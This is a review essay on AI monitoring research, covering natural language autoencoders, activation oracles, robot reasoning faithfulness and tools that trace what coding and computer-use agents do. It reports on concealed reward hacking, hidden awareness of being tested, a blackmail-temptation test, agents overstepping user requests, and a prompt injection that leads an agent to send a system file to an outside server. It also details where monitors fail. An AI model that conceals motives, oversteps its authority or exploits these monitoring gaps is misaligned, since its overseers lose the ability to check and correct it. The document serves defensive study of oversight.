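In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its hidden state at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt a hidden state from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own hidden state. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", as intended. Replacing the original state with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

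Another test used a prompt that rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered in the same way, the model gave odd numbers much more often. They take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) proposes a weaker reading. The edit puts the idea of a penalty into the model's state, so the model may be responding as it would to a prompt that mentioned one. The steering would then show that the state affects the choice, but not that the state was a belief.

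The descriptions have also led researchers to evidence they could check independently. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the model wrote any of it, and sometimes before the prompt gave any plausible cue. This made the researchers suspect faulty training data, and they found examples where the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. I think this is the researchers' best evidence, because the faulty data existed whether or not the NLA was right.

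Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model recognises it is being tested but doesn't write this in its output. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in fewer than 1% of real conversations on Anthropic's website. The rate fell when researchers made test prompts more realistic and rose when they steered the model towards test awareness. Šekrst and Geld object that a state recording only that a prompt looks artificial would change in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against treating the rates as absolute. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the NLA's descriptions showed less test awareness than the model's own written response, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from a long response.

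An auditing test had a clearer right answer, because researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its responses and to conceal this. AI agents then had to discover the motive without seeing the training data. Anthropic reports that they succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in fewer than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. Descriptions from an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the motive, while those from NLAs for a later layer mentioned only some of the resulting habits.

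Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs can reveal what a model can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify a blog author's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every phrasing of the question, it answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own hidden states than from the text. But the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone. A monitor that can use a better model may therefore not need the descriptions for facts like these.

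### How many of the claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions often contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a source the passage didn't mention. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The researchers therefore read descriptions for themes and look for other evidence before trusting a description. They could measure errors only in claims about the text, because they had no record of the model's thoughts to check the other claims against.

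Other researchers repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to see how much the results depend on the warm start. In one version, they had Claude write false summaries instead of its best guesses. Another Claude model then judged whether each claim in the finished NLA's descriptions was true of the text.

| Warm start | FVE before joint training | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
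| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries rebuilt hidden states almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training also made the normal NLA's claims less plausible while its FVE rose. Training did remove some useless content. When the researchers added the same sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, it disappeared within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space without helping to identify the state.

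This was a small model, and the training used a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's standard set-up for it. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 did far better, according to figures that the replication quotes: 64% of its claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Yet its FVE was only 0.61, lower than that of either small NLA. The comparison is rough because the texts and judges differed, but it suggests that a higher FVE does not indicate a more truthful NLA.

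Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the input text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in descriptions from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The descriptions were still informative, because a language model that saw only a description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten options at least 96% of the time.

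These rates may make the NLAs look worse than they are. In the couplet test, a correct claim that the model was planning to write "rabbit" would count as unsupported, because the word wasn't in the text yet. But many errors are invented details. When a text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description included wrong names such as Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell.

It isn't clear whether training generally makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their Claude NLAs made false claims at a roughly constant rate during training. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, and in all three a combined measure of unsupported claims and bad writing rose with FVE.

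### Why accurate rebuilding doesn't require true sentences

Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying a hidden state from explaining it. A sentence can contain enough information to identify the state and still be wrong about what the state does. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "cats" for every text about dogs and "dogs" for every text about cats. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn to swap the words back, and the FVE would be the same as with true descriptions.

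The warm start makes a complete swap unlikely, but a description can still contain false claims that the reconstructor ignores. In the Qwen replication, even the deliberately false summaries usually quoted the last words of the text correctly. Those words matter a great deal for reconstruction, since an NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67.

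Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took descriptions from a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, replaced 1,517 specific claims with false ones, one at a time, and measured whether the rebuilt state got worse. Only about 2% of the replacements made it noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, since the same kind of test detected a topic known to be in the state only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm, but masking their content words ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the general subject.

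False claims can also carry information. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes in which he knew every fact. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor depended on. A separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored this wording but still relied on the true claims.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their Claude NLAs for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against codes in word choice or order. But the French word for "cats" still means cats, so the test would miss a code like the one with cats and dogs.

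Training can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues give an example with four possible hidden states, which can be pictured as arrows pointing north, south, east and west. A true description that narrows the choice to north or south halves the possibilities. But the average of north and south is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the reconstructor's best guess doesn't improve and the verbalizer gets no reward.

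They therefore reward descriptions for narrowing the range of possible states, even when the best single guess doesn't improve. Compared with their ordinary NLAs, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B and from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Bazzani and Mossing instead used a language model as a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones during the last 50 training steps. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The judge can also only reward claims it can check against the text, so this training doesn't directly test the NLA's descriptions of a model's plans.

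### Asking an activation oracle

An activation oracle answers a specific question about a hidden state instead of writing an open description. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The tasks included answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying texts and predicting the words before or after a given point.

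Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often give wrong answers and will answer even when their confidence is low.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested whether a monitor can tell an oracle's correct answers from its wrong ones. They used 20 secret words and 6,000 questions for each of four oracles. In the table, AUROC measures how well each confidence score separates correct answers from wrong ones.

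| Oracle | Correct in free text | Correct when scoring a list of 20 words | AUROC, number the oracle writes | AUROC, agreement among 20 answers | AUROC, scoring the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

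An oracle's stated confidence was useless for judging whether its answer was right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher numbers, on average, when it was wrong. Scoring a list of possible answers gave the best measure of confidence. This method suits a monitor whose question has a known set of answers, such as which of five objects the arm is about to grasp. An auditor looking for an unknown motive has no such list and must rely on a weaker signal, such as agreement among repeated answers.

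An oracle may also answer by working out the surrounding text from the hidden state and then reasoning from that text, as any reader could. This is called text inversion, and it resembles the way a latent action can carry the appearance of the next frame. To discourage it, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, trained oracles to predict what a model would write next in cases where the preceding text made this hard to guess. They also supplied hidden states from several layers. These changes and two smaller ones raised the score on their benchmark, AObench, from 0.24 to 0.44, where guessing scores 0.

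The improved oracles were less vague but still frequently invented details. Filtering answers by agreement again improved accuracy. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of answers were correct without filtering. When Bauer and colleagues asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were correct, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer. But this filter can't remove mistakes that the oracle makes consistently.

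### A robot's written reasoning

Some VLAs write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can read it without access to hidden states. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a "faithfulness gap" between the written plan and the physical outcome of the robot's actions.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action. Suppose a car's policy writes that it is changing lanes because a fallen tree blocks the road. If this is the real reason, the car should stay in its lane when the tree is removed from the image.

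Foutter and colleagues examined Alpamayo, a family of driving models, before and after training that rewarded paths close to an expert driver's. For 200 samples, an annotator judged whether the two versions' written reasoning differed and whether it fitted the scene. The path often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They call the link between reasoning and path quality weak and inconclusive. The comparison is indirect, since they didn't change the reasoning to see whether the path would change too. It shows that better driving doesn't guarantee better explanations, but it doesn't measure how often an explanation is false.

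They then trained a critic called Pinocchio to check whether the scene description fits the image, the justification follows from the description, the chosen manoeuvre follows from the justification, and the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. Rewarding a policy for passing these checks improved its faithfulness score by 18% over training on path error alone, and by 4% over an existing method that rewards agreement between reasoning and action. On edited images of rare events, the policy responded to the change 1.6 times as well as a leading existing policy.

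Foutter and colleagues prove that a fully faithful policy would pass a perfect version of these checks. But a policy can also pass while choosing its movement in some other way and writing a plausible explanation for it. A monitor can therefore raise an alarm when there is a mismatch, but it can't treat a match as proof that the policy acted for the stated reason.

### Checks that make a description more credible

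A description deserves more trust when evidence from outside the NLA supports it, as the training data did in the Russian case. Checking whether a claim recurs at neighbouring tokens takes less work, and an independent reconstructor can reveal a private code in the descriptions. A probe can test a particular claim, but only if the hidden state contains the relevant fact in a form the probe can read.

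Dingeto trained the language model itself to keep chosen facts readable. In a small model, an independent probe then ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for an ordinary version. When an adversary edited the descriptions to contain lies but kept the rebuilding score high, the probe still scored 0.95, while the ordinary version's probe fell to 0.51. However, somebody has to choose the facts in advance, which gives up much of the advantage of an open description.

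A monitor that reads descriptions of internal states should also outperform one that reads only inputs and outputs. Bazzani and Mossing cite a test in which several methods for reading hidden states, including NLAs, tried to predict whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. None did better than reading the transcript alone. This is a serious weakness for monitoring, which often aims to predict what a policy will do in slightly different circumstances.

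Speed is another obstacle to using NLAs on robots. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each hidden state, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Averaging hidden states before describing them would require fewer descriptions, but Bazzani and Mossing found that it can dilute brief signals. Averaging made secret words harder to recover. It helped with longer passages in which a model had invented a result, until the averaging window grew longer than the passage. Averaging might therefore hide a brief event such as a gripper opening. For now, NLAs seem better suited to investigating a failure afterwards than to stopping a robot arm in time to prevent one.

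Robots would nevertheless be a good way to test whether the descriptions are true, because their sensors record what happens next. Researchers could train an NLA on a VLA's hidden states, check each claim about the coming movement against the joint sensors and camera, and compare its accuracy with predictions from an ordinary vision-language model given the same images and instruction. They could also change one claim at a time, such as which object the arm will grasp, and rebuild the hidden states from the original and edited descriptions. They would then steer the policy with the difference between the two states and see whether the arm changes its target. If the descriptions predicted movements better than the outside model and the edits had the stated effects, there would be good reason to use claims of that kind in monitoring. If the descriptions predicted no better, the monitor could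 skip the NLA and use the scene directly. If the predictions were accurate but the edits didn't work, that would suggest the descriptions capture something the policy represents but doesn't use.

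## Can an action be judged without knowing what was asked?

An agent with access to someone's computer deletes a file of old notes. The agent is doing its job if the user asked it to clean up the folder, but if the user asked for a summary of the folder, it has destroyed something nobody told it to touch. The command, the file and the entry in the operating system's log are the same in both cases. Because the agent is a language model acting through software, a monitor can log every step exactly in a documented format, with no scale or learned decoder that could introduce errors. Even this exact record doesn't show whether the deletion was what the user asked for.

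In *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue that an action usually can't be judged without knowing what was asked. One of them reviewed all 45 attack tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two benchmarks that test whether agents obey instructions planted in outside text, and for every task could construct an ordinary situation in which a user might ask for the same action. For example, sending someone's passport and bank details to an outside address could be part of a visa application, and moving $30,000 in instalments of under $10,000 could be a down payment made within a daily transfer limit.

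A plausible story may still be unlikely, though. A monitor that pauses a string of transfers just under $10,000 will probably be right more often than not. The exercise shows that a monitor can't be certain from the action alone, but it doesn't show how often a good guess would be wrong.

The monitor also needs information about who made the request. If a web page contains an instruction to delete the agent's stored summaries, the agent has received a request, but not from anyone entitled to make it.

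### A click needs a screen

A mouse click is harder to interpret than a deletion. Agents that work through a graphical interface output commands such as "click at (450, 320)". Liu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual Confused Deputy* that such a command has no meaning without the screenshot. Clicking the same point may save a document in one window and discard it in another.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, treat the outcome of a click as a function of the interface's state and the point clicked. Different points can have the same outcome. For example, a product's picture and its title often open the same page. But benchmarks usually count a click as correct only if it lands inside one marked box. To check the boxes, Yuan and colleagues built a program that clicks hundreds of points on each page of a test website and records what happens, while blocking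 anything that would change the server. They then carried out three models' clicks. Of the clicks outside the box, about one in five on a code-hosting site and about one in three in an online shop still did the right thing. A monitor that compared coordinates with boxes would flag all of these correct clicks as errors.

Knowing that a click will delete something doesn't show whether the user asked for the deletion. Liu and colleagues built a guardrail with two classifiers, one for the part of the screen under the click and one for the agent's written reasoning. In 20 scenarios with plain buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", the image classifier missed every dangerous click, while the text classifier caught them all with no false alarms. The text classifier had an easy test because the reasoning stated the harm outright, such as sending stolen keys. An agent that gave a false reason, or none,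 would be much harder to catch. In another test, the guardrail blocked all seven harmful actions but also two of six harmless ones, a legitimate "Send" and a deletion the user had requested.

### Two kinds of record

An agent's own software produces an application log, which records the prompts, the model's responses and the tool calls that the software declares. The operating system produces a system log, which records process, file and network activity. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy up some code, and the agent writes a script and runs it.

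| Event | Application log | System log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user makes the request | The full text | Nothing |
| The agent runs the script | A tool call such as "run script" | A new process |
| The script deletes a file | Usually nothing | The process and the file |
| Another program later reads a file the script wrote | Nothing | The read, usually with no link to the agent |

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared an application log with the paper's own system-level monitor on one workload, in which an agent's script wrote and renamed a file that an unrelated program later read. The application log, from a tool called Langfuse, recorded only what happened inside the agent's software. The system-level monitor reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, across two versions of the monitor and two types of processor. Because it doesn't record prompts, it could connect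 the read to the agent but couldn't show whether anyone had asked for it.

### Matching the two records

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that collects both kinds of information and joins them. The tool uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. Some of these programs copy the agent's messages to and from the language model when the agent's software encrypts or decrypts them. Others record new processes, opened files and network connections. Developers don't have to change the agent's code.

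AgentSight uses three clues to match an action to a message:

- Ancestry: the process descends from the agent's own process.
- Timing: the action comes within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the model's response.
- Content: a file name, web address or command in the response reappears in the system call.

A second language model then reads the joined record and judges whether the actions fit the stated goal. In tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, AgentSight made studying a code repository take 3.4% longer, writing code 4.9% longer and compiling 0.4% longer.

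One of the three case studies tested the assumption that an agent takes instructions only from its user. Text from a web page redirected an agent that was building a program, and the agent sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the actions as not fitting the task. In the other two cases, AgentSight revealed an agent that kept repeating a failed web search and a team of six agents that delayed each other by locking shared files.

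Zheng and colleagues overstate their case when they write that the three clues together "definitively" establish cause. Two commands in the same half second can both fit a response, and a slow command can fall outside the window. They report no rate of missed or false matches, and a single detected attack can't show how often the second model would flag an agent that was doing what its user wanted.

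### Labels that follow the effects

AgentSight's clues also fail when an agent's action takes effect later, through a program the agent didn't start. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels the effects instead of matching them afterwards. When the agent sends a new prompt to its language model, the tool gives the exchange a number inside the kernel. The number then spreads by fixed rules. A new process inherits it from its parent, a file gets it from the process that writes to it, and any process that opens or runs the file gets it from the file. Network connections carry it in a similar way.

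Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two attacks. The first broke the assumption that effects soon follow the request. An agent set up a scheduled task, which the operating system ran later, outside the agent's process tree. The second broke the assumption that sessions are independent, because one session altered an instruction file that a later session followed. AgentLoupe traced both effects back to the exchanges that had caused them. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would have missed both links, but they leave a side-by-side test for future work.

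They did compare the running times of the two tools, averaged over five runs. The figures are increases over running without a monitor.

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without spreading labels | AgentLoupe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Studying a repository | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

Spreading the labels accounts for most of AgentLoupe's overhead, but the larger risk is that labels spread too far. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a language model mixes all its inputs, so for now a cautious monitor has to give the output every label that any input carried. Soon everything has every label, and the labels are useless. AgentLoupe avoids some of this by starting a new label with each independent prompt and keeping only a link to the old one. That keeps the records readable, but someone investigating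 an incident has to decide which links matter. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often their labels spread too far or not far enough.

Agent-Warden's stated limits suggest where such errors come from. The monitor falsely links a finished process to its parent when the parent never used the result. It also misses some ways of reading and writing files, and it loses a file's label if the computer restarts.

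### When one code stands for several steps

These tools are designed for agents that write their commands out in full. In *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose replacing recurring parts of an agent's output with single learned codes to save computing time. They also call these codes latent actions, but each one stands for text that may cover several steps, not for a change between video frames.

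A code is only safe to use if all its expansions have the same effect. In symbols, for any two expansions *a* and *a*′ and any earlier history *h*,

*T*(*h* followed by *a*) ≈ *T*(*h* followed by *a*′)

where *T* is what happens next, as far as it matters for the task. Nobody can check this for every possible history, so Huang and colleagues use a substitute. They measure how predictable the next word is after a piece of text *s*:

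*H*(*s*) = −Σ *p*(*w* | *s*) log₂ *p*(*w* | *s*)

Here *p*(*w* | *s*) is how often word *w* follows *s* in the agent's past runs. *H* is 0 if the same word always follows, and *H* is 2 if four words follow equally often. Only frequent pieces of text with a low *H* become codes. Search queries and other task-specific details stay in plain text.

With Qwen3-8B, replacing some of the agent's text with codes cut its output by 27% on a question-answering benchmark and by 3% on a web-browsing one, and scores rose on both. Replacing more of the text improved performance at first, but performance collapsed once codes began to replace details such as the search query.

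But predictable text can have an unpredictable effect. A command to empty the current folder might always come before the same confirmation message, and so pass the filter, although which files it deletes depends on the folder. These codes are still much easier for a monitor to read than a robot's latent actions, because each one replaces a known piece of text and a list of the replacements would be enough to expand it. Even a code that met the condition perfectly wouldn't resolve the original ambiguity, since an action with the same effect every time can be right for one request and wrong for another.

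### What the request adds

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a classifier that approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. The developers tested it with different inputs. When the classifier saw only the agent's tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. Adding the user's messages fixed this, but the classifier then missed more dangerous actions. Adding the agent's messages and tool results made it worse at catching actions that went too far, perhaps because the agent's explanations influenced its decisions.

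The chosen version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. A user who asks the agent to "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Showing the classifier the user's request therefore removes one kind of error but allows it to misjudge what the user authorised.

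Some actions are bad enough to block regardless of what the user asked for. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists sending code or secrets to an outside destination as one of these, and users who still want to do it must run the command themselves or leave auto mode. To apply this rule, the monitor needs more information than the command itself, because uploading code to a team's private repository is routine but uploading it to a public one may be a leak. The monitor can check whether a repository is public without interpreting what the user wanted.

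In the same article, Anthropic reports that 1,053 paid testers, each shown one clearly dangerous command during a coding session, blocked it 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers knew what they were working on, so context doesn't help much if people approve prompts out of habit.

An earlier benchmark also suggests that many harms are visible in the commands. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had agents carry out malicious tasks, such as disabling a firewall, and asked language models to spot them. The monitors caught only modestly fewer tasks when given neither the instruction nor the agent's reasoning. But they missed cases like copying a folder of pictures, which looks like a backup without the instruction to prepare the pictures for theft. The study measured only how many malicious tasks the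 monitors caught, so it can't show how many ordinary backups they would have stopped.

A monitor could also turn the request into rules before the agent starts. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, propose generating a policy that a person can check for each task. But the translation can also go wrong. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) compared policies across repeated generations and found an average similarity of only 0.76.

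### A test on real sessions

Invented pairs, like the two deletions at the start, can't show how often a monitor needs the request. A monitor that reads only the action must give both actions in a pair the same verdict, so it always gets one wrong. A better test would use a random sample of actions from real sessions. Reviewers would judge each action from the command and the state of the computer, then judge it again after reading the request. A monitor could judge uploads of secrets without the request if the reviewers' verdicts on them almost never changed, but it would need the request for deletions if those verdicts often changed.

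Measuring the errors from matching needs a separate experiment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, found no benchmark that covers the whole chain. Researchers could run several agents at once, with some tasks delayed, and give each request its own files so that they knew which request had led to each action. The same monitor would then judge the actions three times, using AgentSight's matches, AgentLoupe's labels and the true links between requests and actions. Any extra mistakes with the first two would come from the matching. Any mistakes with the true links would come from the monitor misjudging what the request allowed.
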